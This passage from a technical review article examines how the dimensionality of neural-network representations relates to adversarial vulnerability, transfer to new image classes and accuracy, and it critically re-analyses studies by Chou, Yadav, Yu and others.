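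On this theory, a low-dimensional layer could be more vulnerable because the same features have to share fewer directions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the mechanism on a small artificial task. Each input held evidence for several classes, and the network had to pick the class with the most evidence after passing the input through a narrow layer. When that layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Adding classes without widening the layer steadily lowered robust accuracy. The directions of the attacks also closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match).

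The theory could also explain why an attack made for one network often fools another. When the training data did not determine how the features were arranged, networks with different random starting weights arranged them differently, and 5 per cent of attacks transferred between networks. When correlations in the data made every network arrange the features in nearly the same way, 98 per cent transferred.

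Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer just before the classifier in vision transformers. Attacks on these networks had side effects on the scores of uninvolved classes. For example, an attack that made the network mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". For each attack, they compared these side effects with those predicted from the overlaps between the classifier's weights. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. Narrowing the layer also lowered clean accuracy, from 89 to 59 per cent, but a ResNet-50 whose accuracy fell less showed the same trend in the overlaps.

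The same trend appeared without a narrow layer when the researchers increased weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. As they raised it from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of principal components needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the attacks and the overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary regularization may make networks more vulnerable by reducing their dimensionality, which would contradict Leavitt and Morcos's finding that lower-dimensional networks withstand attacks better. But the correlation does not measure how often the attacks succeed, so the result does not show whether the networks became easier to fool.

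If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, confirmed this in toy networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units. Making the features rarer increased superposition and generally made the networks more vulnerable. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension and roughly halved the average interference between features. Some networks were more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, probably because robustness also depends on how the features are arranged.

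Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them for each input. Gorton and Lewis reasoned that activations with less superposition should be easier to rebuild. In ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the autoencoders rebuilt activations more accurately when the network had been adversarially trained. Attacked images also activated more dictionary entries than clean ones. In the last group of layers, the average number of active entries rose from 126 to 351 under projected gradient descent but barely changed under the fast gradient sign method.

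Gorton and Lewis write that they can't think of a change other than reduced superposition that would make the activations easier to rebuild. Lower dimensionality is an obvious alternative, since a few directions can capture most of the variance when the eigenspectrum is steep. Kong and colleagues provide independent evidence for it, having found steeper spectra in most of their robustly trained networks. The autoencoder result may therefore reflect lower dimensionality, whether or not superposition also fell.

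Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured the number of features more directly and got a mixed result. They also trained sparse autoencoders, but applied the formula for effective rank to the dictionary entries' shares of the total activation. Because the dictionary can have more entries than the layer has units, the resulting count can exceed the layer's width, which an effective rank cannot. Dividing the count by the width gives the number of effective features per unit, which correlated with the true value at 0.94 in toy models with known features.

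Bereska and colleagues applied the measure to several types of network, including ResNet-18, trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare, adversarial training increased both robustness and the number of effective features. The number fell when the task was complex or the network was small. A fall in ResNet-18 on ImageNet would fit this second case, so Gorton and Lewis's findings may be correct for that network without holding in general. However, the increase on simple tasks contradicts the idea that networks become robust only by reducing superposition.

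## Forecasting performance on new image classes from the shape of known ones

On image classes that a network never saw in training, networks with higher-dimensional representations have mostly done better, the opposite of the pattern in most of the adversarial studies. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed evidence in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*. They wanted to forecast how well a network's representations transfer to new classes, using a quantity computed from familiar images alone. They compare it to cholesterol, which doctors linked to heart disease well before they understood the biology.

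Their two preferred quantities describe the shape of each class separately. Both come from GLUE, a framework that Chou, Kim and colleagues developed mainly for brain recordings (*Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*, 2024).

### Object manifolds and the critical number of neurons

GLUE treats each class as a solid shape made up of the class's representations at the last hidden layer and all their weighted averages. Chou and colleagues call this shape an object manifold.

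The network's output layer has to separate these shapes with flat boundaries. In a layer of 512 units, a flat boundary can almost always separate 50 cats from 50 dogs, even if the representations are random, so finding one reveals little about the representations. GLUE therefore makes the task harder by random projection. It replaces the 512 activations with fewer random weighted sums, say 20, and tests whether a flat boundary can still separate the classes. The critical number of neurons, $N_{\text{crit}}$, is the smallest number of sums for which a flat boundary can separate the classes at least half the time.

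Chou, Kim and colleagues compare the manifolds to ribbons in a storage box. Ribbons rolled into small balls or lined up in stacks take up less room, and each is easier to pick out. *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network*, which applies GLUE to a brain circuit for smell, adds that the method measures how suitable the representations are for learning a classification, not how well an optimal decoder with access to every neuron would perform.

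GLUE relates $N_{\text{crit}}$ to the geometry of the manifolds by

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\, D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\left(1 + R_{\text{eff}}^{-2}\right)},$$

where $P$ is the number of classes. The other three terms depend on anchor points. For each random draw, the anchor point of a class is the point of its manifold that matters most for placing the boundary. Over many draws, the anchor points of a class scatter around a centre. The effective manifold dimension, $D_{\text{eff}}$, is roughly the number of directions in which they scatter. The effective radius, $R_{\text{eff}}$, is the size of the scatter relative to the centre's distance from the origin. The effective utility, $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$, lies between 0 and 1 and falls when a network compresses its classes without making them easier to separate.

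Suppose two classes have an effective dimension of 10, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9. Then $N_{\text{crit}}$ is $20 / (0.9 \times 2)$, or about 11. Halving only the dimension lowers it to 5.6, halving only the radius lowers it to 4.4, and halving only the utility doubles it to 22.

A very low utility means that the network has compressed its classes far more than it needed to. If training shrinks two classes almost to points, $N_{\text{crit}}$ is about 1 and cannot fall further, because a single random sum already puts two unrelated points on opposite sides of zero half the time. With a dimension of 5 and a radius of 0.01, the formula without utility gives $10 / 10{,}001$, or about 0.001, so utility must also be about 0.001 to bring $N_{\text{crit}}$ back to 1.

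*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that, for artificial classes of known shape, the estimated dimension and radius followed the true ones and $N_{\text{crit}}$ rose with both. For real images, Chou and colleagues took 50 images per class and compared two classes at a time. Because they used so few images, their values of $D_{\text{eff}}$ can be compared between networks but not with figures from other papers. $D_{\text{eff}}$ also differs from local intrinsic dimension, which Yu and colleagues measured in ImageNet models without using class labels.

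### Why easier classes can mean worse transfer

In the formula, a lower $D_{\text{eff}}$ makes the known classes easier to separate, but Chou and colleagues found that it forecasts worse accuracy on new classes. One of their networks, RegNet_X_1.6GF, shows both effects. Its newer set of weights has a lower effective dimension than its older set (9.2 against 11.4) and a slightly lower utility. If the radius is the same, the newer set's $N_{\text{crit}}$ is about 17 per cent lower. The newer set is also more accurate on ImageNet (79.7 per cent against 77.0), but a linear probe trained to recognize car models reached only 40.5 per cent accuracy on it, compared with 54.0 per cent on the older set.

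The two effects are compatible because the formula describes the known classes, while the probe has to separate new ones. Variation within a known class can distinguish two new classes. For example, a network that only has to tell cars from lorries can ignore the shape of the headlights, which makes its "car" cloud more compact. The probe may then have little information for telling one model of car from another.

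Earlier work had found similar effects by comparing the layers of a single network. Some of it concerns neural collapse, a state that classifiers approach late in training, in which the representations of each class cluster tightly around their mean and the class means are as far apart as possible. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) measured collapse in the layers of a VGG-17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with more collapse transferred worse to new classes (a correlation of −0.60) but were better at detecting unfamiliar images (0.77). Tight clusters leave empty space between them, and unfamiliar images that land there are easy to spot. Someone who chooses a network for its high $D_{\text{eff}}$ may therefore get one that is worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

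The other line of research concerns the tunnel effect. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on every layer of several image classifiers. In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, probes came within 5 per cent of the network's final accuracy by the seventh of 19 layers. The remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, mostly compressed the representations until the number of directions with non-negligible variance was close to the number of classes. They then trained probes on ten classes from CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar pictures with 100 other classes. Accuracy on these new classes usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel, then declined along with dimensionality.

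These results help someone decide which layer of a network to use. Chou and colleagues instead held the layer fixed and compared whole networks.

### A controlled experiment on CIFAR-10

Chou and colleagues trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, using five main architectures: ResNet-18, VGG-19, MobileNet, EfficientNet-B0 and DenseNet-121. They trained each with two optimizers (rules for adjusting the weights), SGD and AdamW. For each pairing of architecture and optimizer, they trained 48 networks, combining four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. They also varied the size of the ResNet and VGG networks. All the networks they kept were good by the usual standard, with training accuracy above 99 per cent and test accuracy between 88 and 95 per cent.

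They then trained a linear probe on each network's last hidden layer to classify either CIFAR-100 or downsized ImageNet images. Probe accuracy varied widely between networks with nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10. They looked for a property of the CIFAR-10 representations that would predict probe accuracy.

They tried 18 candidates. Besides $D_{\text{eff}}$ and utility, the main ones were:

- the participation ratio of each class's cloud, which weights all images equally instead of emphasizing anchor points;
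- numerical rank, the measure from the tunnel studies, which counts the directions whose variance is at least a thousandth of the largest;
- NC1, a measure of neural collapse that compares the variance within classes with the variance between them, so that a low value means strong collapse;
- the average distance between representations of the same class;
- confidence scores, computed from the network's outputs, which researchers normally use to detect unfamiliar inputs.

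The table, based on Chou and colleagues' conference poster, summarizes the correlations with probe accuracy on the new classes. There are 16 settings, each a combination of architecture, optimizer and set of new classes.

| Measured on CIFAR-10 test images | Lowest correlation | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Effective utility | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
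| Participation ratio | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Within-class distance | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Numerical rank | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Neural collapse (NC1) | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (AUROC) | −0.79 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Test accuracy | −0.96 | −0.11 | 0.76 |

$D_{\text{eff}}$ is the most dependable of these measures, but its lead over the participation ratio comes mainly from two settings. With AdamW, the participation ratio's correlation was only 0.24 for VGG-19 and 0.20 for EfficientNet-B0, compared with 0.79 and 0.70 for $D_{\text{eff}}$. In the other 14 settings, the participation ratio never fell below 0.67, and in four of them it beat $D_{\text{eff}}$. Most of the predictive signal therefore seems to come from how many directions each class occupies, however one counts them. Utility adds little, since its correlation was within 0.08 of $D_{\text{eff}}$'s in every setting.

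Chou and colleagues describe ordinary test accuracy as a weak and inconsistent predictor, but their results show inconsistency more than weakness. For VGG-19 trained with SGD, test accuracy had a stronger correlation with transfer performance than any geometric measure did, but it was negative (−0.96), meaning that networks with better test accuracy transferred worse. The correlation was negative in nine of the 11 SGD settings and positive in all five AdamW settings. Test accuracy was often informative, but nobody could have known the sign of the correlation in advance. NC1 had a similar problem, since its correlation reversed sign in three of the AdamW settings, while the correlation for $D_{\text{eff}}$ was positive in every setting.

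The networks in each setting differ only in learning rate, weight decay and random seed, so $D_{\text{eff}}$ and transfer may both simply respond to learning rate and weight decay. Stevinson and colleagues found that stronger weight decay greatly reduced the number of dimensions in a vision transformer. Someone who trained the networks would already know the weight decay and could perhaps predict transfer from it without measuring any geometry. The experiment can't rule this out because the 18 candidates don't include the training settings. The p-values also treat networks that differ only in random seed as separate evidence, which makes the correlations look more certain than they are.

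### Choosing between public ImageNet models

A fairer test uses networks that other people trained for their own reasons. PyTorch, a software library, distributes two sets of weights, v1 and v2, for many architectures. The v2 weights are more accurate on ImageNet, often because of better training recipes. For 20 such architectures, Chou and colleagues predicted that one set of weights would transfer better if its $D_{\text{eff}}$ and its utility on ImageNet images were both higher by more than the estimation error. Otherwise they made no prediction. They tested transfer by training linear probes on nine other datasets, covering pets, flowers, food, wild species, places, cars, textures, aircraft and skin lesions.

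They report that the rule was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73 per cent, whereas choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37 per cent of the time. The text refers to 15 pairs of weights, which would give 135 comparisons across nine datasets, but the paper's table lists only 14 pairs, which account for both the 126 comparisons and the 92 successes. The missing pair is on the poster, labelled ResNeXt-101, with five correct predictions out of nine. Including it changes the result only slightly, to 97 of 135, or 72 per cent.

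The baseline of 37 per cent is a bigger problem. The exact figure, 37.22 per cent, corresponds to 67 of 180, which is the number of comparisons for all 20 architectures. It therefore probably includes architectures for which the rule made no prediction. Counting from the paper's table gives a like-for-like comparison:

| Rule for choosing weights | Correct out of 126 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Higher $D_{\text{eff}}$ and utility | 92 | 73% |
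| Always v1 (lower ImageNet accuracy) | 85 | 67% |
| Always v2 (higher ImageNet accuracy) | 40 | 32% |

Choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy was wrong so often that choosing the one with lower accuracy worked nearly as well as the geometric rule. The geometric rule chose v1 for 13 of the 14 architectures. Its whole advantage over always choosing v1 came from Wide ResNet-50, where it chose v2 and was right on eight of nine datasets. Nobody could have made that choice from ImageNet accuracy alone, but it is a single decision. Eight of the 14 architectures also belong to one family, RegNet, so the 126 comparisons provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

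Two further details favour the rule. If the baseline is indeed 67 of 180, ImageNet accuracy was right in half of the comparisons outside the table (27 of 54). Nearly all of these involve architectures for which the rule made no prediction, and neither set of weights seems to have been consistently better there. Also, for the convolutional networks, the weights the rule chose were at most about 2 percentage points worse when it was wrong, but up to 17 points better, on aircraft, when it was right.

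The mistakes were more serious for the two largest vision transformers. For the transformers, Chou and colleagues used "v1" for networks that keep the features they learned from a much larger image collection and only add a linear classifier for ImageNet, and "v2" for networks that were trained further on ImageNet, end to end. The rule favoured v1 for both of the largest transformers, but was right on only four of nine datasets for ViT-L/16 and one of nine for ViT-H/14. On wild species, ViT-H/14 reached 59.6 per cent with the v1 weights and 69.8 per cent with the v2 weights. The further training lowered $D_{\text{eff}}$, as one would expect if it made the networks more specialized, but transfer mostly improved.

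Other geometric measures, alone or in pairs, scored between 62 and 76 per cent on this task, and some slightly beat the main rule, which uses $D_{\text{eff}}$ and utility. Chou and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they aimed to show the value of such measures in general, not to find the best one. But always choosing v1 scores 67 per cent on the pairs in the table, so a measure that scores close to 62 per cent may be of little use.

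The forecasts also apply only to frozen networks. When Chou and colleagues trained all the weights on flowers or cars, v1 and v2 ended up with similar accuracy, although v1 sometimes learned faster at first. They also trained every probe with the same settings, so some of the differences between frozen networks could reflect how well those settings suited the scale of each network's activations.

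### Corrupted images and untrained networks

The relationship did not hold for corruption shift. Chou and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10C, which contains the same ten classes with corruptions such as noise, fog and changes in contrast. Ordinary test accuracy was usually the best predictor, and the geometric pattern varied with the type of corruption.

This difference makes sense because a network given a foggy picture of a dog still uses its own output layer to choose among the classes it learned. If it has discarded details that distinguish other classes, the loss matters only when it has to tell those classes apart.

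Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, had already observed that accuracy on corrupted images can improve while accuracy on new classes falls. They varied a scale factor that controls how fast a network's inner layers learn relative to its output layer. The extremes are lazy learning, where the inner layers hardly change and the network uses nearly random features, and rich learning, where the inner layers adapt strongly to the task. As they made training on CIFAR-10 richer, accuracy kept improving on both CIFAR-10 and its corrupted version, CIFAR-10C. Probe accuracy on the new classes in CIFAR-100 also improved at first, but dropped sharply in the richest training.

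They also measured the manifolds of the new classes. In VGG-11, the drop came mainly from a larger radius and a greater overlap between the directions of the class centres and the directions of variation within classes. In ResNet-18, the new classes' dimension rose. A high dimension can therefore be a good sign when measured on the known classes and a bad sign when measured on the new ones, where the formula for $N_{\text{crit}}$ applies directly.

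Untrained networks have a very high manifold dimension and transfer badly, because their classes spread out in directions that have little to do with what the images show. As a network trains, its dimension falls and its transfer improves, until at some point further compression starts to hurt it. $D_{\text{eff}}$ therefore can't be used to compare a trained network with a half-trained one, and Chou and colleagues restrict their claim to networks that have learned the original task about equally well.

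### Do specialized features explain the pattern?

Chou and colleagues interpret low $D_{\text{eff}}$ and low utility as a sign of overspecialization, where a network relies on a small set of features and uses them inefficiently. They connect this with shortcut learning, in which a network may, for example, learn to recognize cows by the grass around them and then fail when a cow stands on a beach.

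The link with shortcuts is weak. Chou and colleagues did not identify any of the features that their networks used. The example of a cow on a beach also involves a familiar class in an unfamiliar setting. In this respect it resembles corruption shift, where the geometric measures lost their predictive power. A test on familiar classes with misleading backgrounds would show whether $D_{\text{eff}}$ can detect shortcuts, but the paper does not include one.

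A more modest explanation is that networks discard whatever their training classes do not require. If so, training on more classes should preserve more information, and Masarczyk and colleagues found evidence of this. They trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-100 and tested them with probes on CIFAR-10. With more training classes, the tunnel was shorter and transfer accuracy dropped at a later layer. Adding images without adding classes made less difference. In VGG-19, the tunnel was equally long after training on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which also has ten classes but five times as many images.

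The experiment of Chou, Le and colleagues also fits this explanation, since the richest training adapts the features most closely to the task. Harun and colleagues tried to prevent the compression by adding a penalty that pushes each representation away from its nearest neighbour in the training batch, which keeps classes from shrinking to points. They applied the penalty to the main part of the network and attached a second part, designed to encourage collapse, to classify known classes and detect unfamiliar inputs. They report that reducing collapse in the main part improved transfer. This comes closest to a causal test, but the penalty also pushes apart images of different classes, so it changes more than the dimension of each class.

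The results for the largest vision transformers are harder to explain. Chou and colleagues cite Galanti and colleagues, who found that neural collapse can extend to new classes if a network trains on enough classes with enough images. The new classes would then form tight clusters, and compression would do less harm. This may have happened in ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, which were trained on far more varied images than the other networks, but nobody has tested this explanation.

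For the convolutional networks, part of the pattern may come from the training recipes. Chou and colleagues mention label smoothing as one of the techniques behind the v2 weights. It trains a network to give the right class slightly less than full probability, and Harun and colleagues note that it strengthens neural collapse. If label smoothing both compresses the classes and harms transfer, $D_{\text{eff}}$ could be a useful warning sign even if low dimension doesn't cause the poor transfer. A rule based on $D_{\text{eff}}$ might then fail for networks whose recipes differ in other ways.

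There appears to be no published critique or independent replication of the 2026 paper. *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry*, an earlier workshop version, reports the same relationship and is not separate evidence. In an independent study, *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Yadav (2026) analysed 52 pretrained ImageNet models from 13 architecture families and found that a higher "effective dimension" went with higher accuracy, with a partial correlation of 0.75. In Chou and colleagues' pairs, the more accurate weights usually had the lower $D_{\text{eff}}$. These findings need not conflict, because Yadav's measure makes no use of class labels. A network that pulls each class together while moving the classes apart in many directions could score higher on a measure of all the representations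 together and lower on $D_{\text{eff}}$.

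## Image classifiers in which global and local dimension point opposite ways

Studies disagree over whether more accurate image classifiers have higher-dimensional or lower-dimensional representations. Two studies based on nearest-neighbour distances found a lower dimension in the more accurate networks, while Yadav's study of 52 classifiers, which used covariance eigenvalues, found a higher one. All three measured accuracy on the classes the networks had learned.

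### Intrinsic dimension from layer to layer

The older result comes from Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*. They used the two-neighbour estimator, TwoNN, which takes the ratio $\mu$ of each point's distance to its second neighbour and its distance to its first. In $d$ dimensions the logarithm of this ratio averages $1/d$, so for $N$ points the maximum-likelihood estimate is

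$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_i}.$$

A point's second-nearest neighbour is typically about 9 per cent farther away than its nearest in 12 dimensions, and about 4 per cent farther away in 25. Ansuini and colleagues call TwoNN a global estimator because it gives one figure for a whole dataset, but it uses only distances within very small neighbourhoods.

In 14 ImageNet classifiers from the AlexNet, VGG and ResNet families, the estimated local dimension of the representations of images from a single class rose in the early layers and then fell. In the VGG and ResNet networks, it peaked at 100 to 120, between a fifth and two fifths of the way through the layers.

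The networks were compared by the dimension of their last hidden layer, estimated from about 2,000 training images drawn from all the classes. The estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet. Networks with a lower dimension tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.94 between dimension and the share of test images for which the right class was not among the network's top five guesses. Within the ResNet family alone it was 0.99, though from only five networks.

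Two controls suggest that the low final dimension is related to learning something that generalizes. In a VGG-16 with random weights, the estimated dimension was nearly flat across the layers. The other control was a small network trained on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, which it could only memorize. It fitted the training images perfectly, but its estimated dimension rose in the last layers instead of falling.

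About 200 principal components accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in the last hidden layer of VGG-16, while the TwoNN estimate of its dimension was about 18. The component count changed across layers in much the same way in trained and untrained networks. When the researchers replaced the representations with random Gaussian points that had the same covariance, the TwoNN estimate was far higher and kept growing as they added points. They concluded that the representations lie on curved surfaces, but tight clusters could produce the same contrast, because the Gaussian points have no clusters.

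*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proved that the rise in the early layers cannot be a rise in the true dimension. Nearly every layer of a network is a Lipschitz map, meaning it stretches distances by no more than some fixed factor. Such a map can lower the true dimension, for example by squashing a surface into a line, but it cannot raise it.

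The estimates rise because near and far neighbours move away by similar amounts. If a point's first two neighbours are at distances 1 and 2, the ratio is 2 and the dimension estimated from that point alone is 1.4. Adding 3 to both distances gives 4 and 5, which lowers the ratio to 1.25 and raises the estimate to 4.5.

In three language models and a range of image models, Schulte and Rügamer also found that these estimates closely follow the entropy of the eigenspectrum, the quantity behind effective rank, from layer to layer. Nearest-neighbour estimates may therefore partly reflect how variance spreads over the whole cloud of points. The correlation of 0.94 still stands, because an estimate can predict accuracy without being the true dimension. But if local and global measures move together through the layers of one network, it is less obvious why they should point opposite ways across different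 networks.

### Local dimension in ConvNeXt and other models

Yu and colleagues examined whether the size of the neighbourhood matters. Their main models were ConvNeXts, convolutional networks that borrow design features from vision transformers. The appendix lists 60, but many are closely related, such as the same design fine-tuned at two image resolutions. A second analysis covered 20 ConvNeXts, 20 ResNets, three vision transformers and eight ResMLPs, which use dense layers instead of convolutions.

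The researchers took each model's embedding of an image, a single vector that normally comes from the last hidden layer. The photographs came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which also contains fMRI scans of eight people looking at them. To compare a model with the brain, the researchers reduced its embeddings to 300 principal components and fitted a linear regression to predict the response of each small cube of brain tissue. The score is the share of variance the regression explains on held-out photographs. They scored agreement between two models the same way, by predicting one model's embeddings from the other's, and used the most accurate model, a large ConvNeXt, as the common reference.

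When local dimension was estimated from 100 neighbours per point, models with a lower local dimension tended to have higher ImageNet accuracy and agree more closely with the reference model. They also tended to better predict the extrastriate body area, a high-level region of visual cortex, though the differences in prediction were small. Among the ResNets, explained variance ranged only from 0.199 to 0.225.

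The correlations weakened as the neighbourhoods grew. To check whether sample size caused this, Yu and colleagues compared two sets of 1,000 photographs for each model. One contained the nearest neighbours of a randomly chosen photograph, and the other was a random sample of the whole collection. The dimension of the nearest-neighbour set correlated with accuracy and agreement at every neighbourhood size they tried. The correlations for the random sample were weaker and depended on the neighbourhood size.

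The evidence that small neighbourhoods matter is weaker for the match with the brain. In the analysis of several architectures, the researchers used the neighbourhood sizes that had worked best before. These were 50 for accuracy and agreement between models, but 1,000 for the match with the brain. Choosing the size this way tends to make correlations look stronger, and a neighbourhood of 1,000 photographs is hardly local. The appendix on individual participants also describes the correlation between dimension and brain match as positive, which contradicts the main text.

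"Generalization" in the paper's title means accuracy on new photographs of familiar classes, measured on ImageNet-1K, the standard version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. The study does not test corrupted images, new classes or adversarial attacks, so a low local dimension might go with better or worse performance on any of them.

### Effective dimension in 52 classifiers

Yadav's "effective dimension" is the participation ratio, computed from 2,000 images per network. The networks range from 1.2 million to 306 million parameters and from 58 to 86 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. The study compares accuracy with the participation ratio at the output end of the network and with "total compression", defined as log(output ratio / first-layer ratio). Total compression is negative when dimensionality falls between the first layer and the output end.

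| Correlation with accuracy | ImageNet images | ImageNet images, size held constant | CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-10 images, size held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output participation ratio | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Total compression | −0.65 | −0.71 | −0.64 | −0.72 |

Yadav controlled for model size by fitting two straight lines, one predicting dimensionality from the logarithm of the parameter count and the other predicting accuracy from it. The partial correlation is the correlation between the residuals of the two fits.

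The 0.75 figure that the paper emphasizes comes from its transfer test, which is weaker than its name implies. The test measures the participation ratio of the same ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, enlarged to the size the networks expect. The paper describes no linear probe or retraining for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the accuracy being predicted is apparently still ImageNet accuracy. If so, the test shows that the participation ratio predicts ImageNet accuracy even when measured on unfamiliar photographs, but does not test whether it predicts accuracy on unfamiliar data.

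The two rows of the table seem to conflict, because for a given starting dimension, a higher output dimension makes compression less negative. Both results can hold if accurate networks also start from a much higher dimension. A network whose dimension falls from 20 to 10 has a compression of −0.7, while one that falls from 100 to 20 has a higher output dimension and a compression of −1.6. The compression result may largely reflect the first layer, whose design differs between a ResNet and a vision transformer, for example.

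The experiments that Yadav presents as evidence of causation do not support the main finding. Yadav added random noise to the last hidden layer of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. In ResNet-18, this raised the participation ratio from 9.8 to about 229 and lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. In DenseNet-121, accuracy fell by 76 points. A higher participation ratio went with lower accuracy, the reverse of the pattern across the 52 classifiers. The noise raises the ratio by spreading variance over directions that carry no information about the image, but it also corrupts the signal, which is enough to explain the errors.

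The participation ratio can also be misleading when comparing two networks of the same design. In another of the paper's experiments, a ResNet-18 reached 94.4 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an output participation ratio of 4.1. The ResNet-18 in the noise experiment had a higher ratio before any noise, 9.8, but a lower accuracy, 86.8 per cent.

### How both results can be true

Tighter, more widely separated classes could produce both results, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that a share $s$ of the variance lies between classes, spread evenly over $B$ directions, and the rest lies within classes, spread evenly over $W$ other directions. The participation ratio is then

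$$\mathrm{PR} = \left[\frac{s^2}{B} + \frac{(1-s)^2}{W}\right]^{-1}.$$

The centres of 1,000 classes can span 999 directions. If half of the variance lies between classes and each class varies in 20 directions, the participation ratio is about 78. If training raises the between-class share of the variance to 90 per cent and reduces the variation within each class to 10 directions, the participation ratio rises to about 550. The local dimension falls from 20 to 10 if a point's nearest neighbours belong to its own class.

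Another experiment by Yadav suggests that the participation ratio depends heavily on the class centres. Yadav kept only the leading principal components of the last hidden layer in each of the three CIFAR-10 networks. Ten class centres span at most nine directions. With nine of the 512 components, no network lost more than 0.15 percentage points of accuracy, but with eight, the networks lost between 2 and 3.3 points.

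The number of classes could also explain why the correlation between participation ratio and accuracy changes sign for language encoders. Yadav fine-tuned eight of them to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and the more accurate models had lower participation ratios (a correlation of −0.96). Separating two classes takes only one direction, and the best model had a ratio of 1.27. More accurate networks may therefore have ratios closer to the number of directions their classes require, which would mean higher ratios on ImageNet and lower ones on a two-class task. If so, a high participation ratio does not by itself indicate a better model.

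Clusters may also explain why the results of Yu and colleagues changed in large neighbourhoods, which can reach beyond a single cluster. But this explanation fits their study less well because their photographs show natural scenes, which may not form clusters that match ImageNet classes.

Nobody appears to have tested the explanation directly. Ansuini and colleagues came close by applying both kinds of measure to the same networks, but they give a correlation with accuracy only for the nearest-neighbour estimate. Both of the newer studies include ConvNeXts, ResNets and vision transformers, and Yadav measured each network's dimensionality in about two minutes. A researcher could therefore test the explanation by computing both measures for a set of public classifiers, at the same layer and on the same ImageNet photographs, before and after subtracting each class's mean.

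Subtracting the class means removes the variance between classes. If the explanation is right, the participation ratio should correlate positively with accuracy before the subtraction but not after it, and the local dimension should correlate negatively with accuracy both before and after. If the two correlations had the same sign even before the subtraction, the disagreement would come from the choice of networks or photographs.

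### Does model size drive both dimension and accuracy?

Larger models tend to be more accurate, so size might explain the relationship between local dimension and accuracy. Yu and colleagues report that the logarithm of the parameter count has a correlation of −0.756 with local dimension and 0.949 with ImageNet accuracy. If local dimension had no bearing on accuracy and size alone connected them, their correlation would still be about −0.72, the product of these two figures. Yu and colleagues do not hold size constant, so their results cannot show whether local dimension distinguishes good models from bad ones of equal size.

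Size predicts brain match less well. The correlations with agreement between models and with brain match ranged from 0.5 to 0.63. In ResNets trained with one recipe, the score for the extrastriate body area was 0.211 with 18 layers, 0.222 with 50, 0.219 with 101 and 0.216 with 152.

Training data had a similar effect to model size. Most of the ConvNeXts were pretrained on a single dataset, and those pretrained on a larger one had lower local dimension, higher accuracy and closer agreement with other models and with the brain. But ImageNet-12K and ImageNet-22K have many more classes than ImageNet-1K as well as more images, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of more classes from that of more images. If the number of directions left at the end of a network depends on its number of classes, as Masarczyk and colleagues' work suggests, more varied training data might raise global dimension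 while lowering local dimension.

Yadav controlled for parameter count and the correlation became stronger, so raw size does not explain the result for the participation ratio. But parameter count is a poor measure of capacity across model families. EfficientNets reach 78 to 84 per cent accuracy with 5 to 66 million parameters, while VGG networks reach 69 to 74 per cent with 133 to 144 million. Newer designs also come with better training recipes and different hidden widths, either of which could affect both dimensionality and accuracy. Computing the correlation within each family would remove some of these differences.

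Chou and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by comparing pairs of weights for networks of the same size, although the training recipe still differed within each pair. In most pairs, the more accurate version had a lower effective manifold dimension, which suggests that classes are more compact in more accurate networks of a given size. This supports the pattern for local dimension more than the one for the participation ratio.

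### Matching the visual cortex

The relationship between dimensionality and how well a network predicts brain activity is also uncertain. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, found that networks with higher-dimensional representations predict it better, whereas Yu and colleagues found that networks with lower local dimension do.

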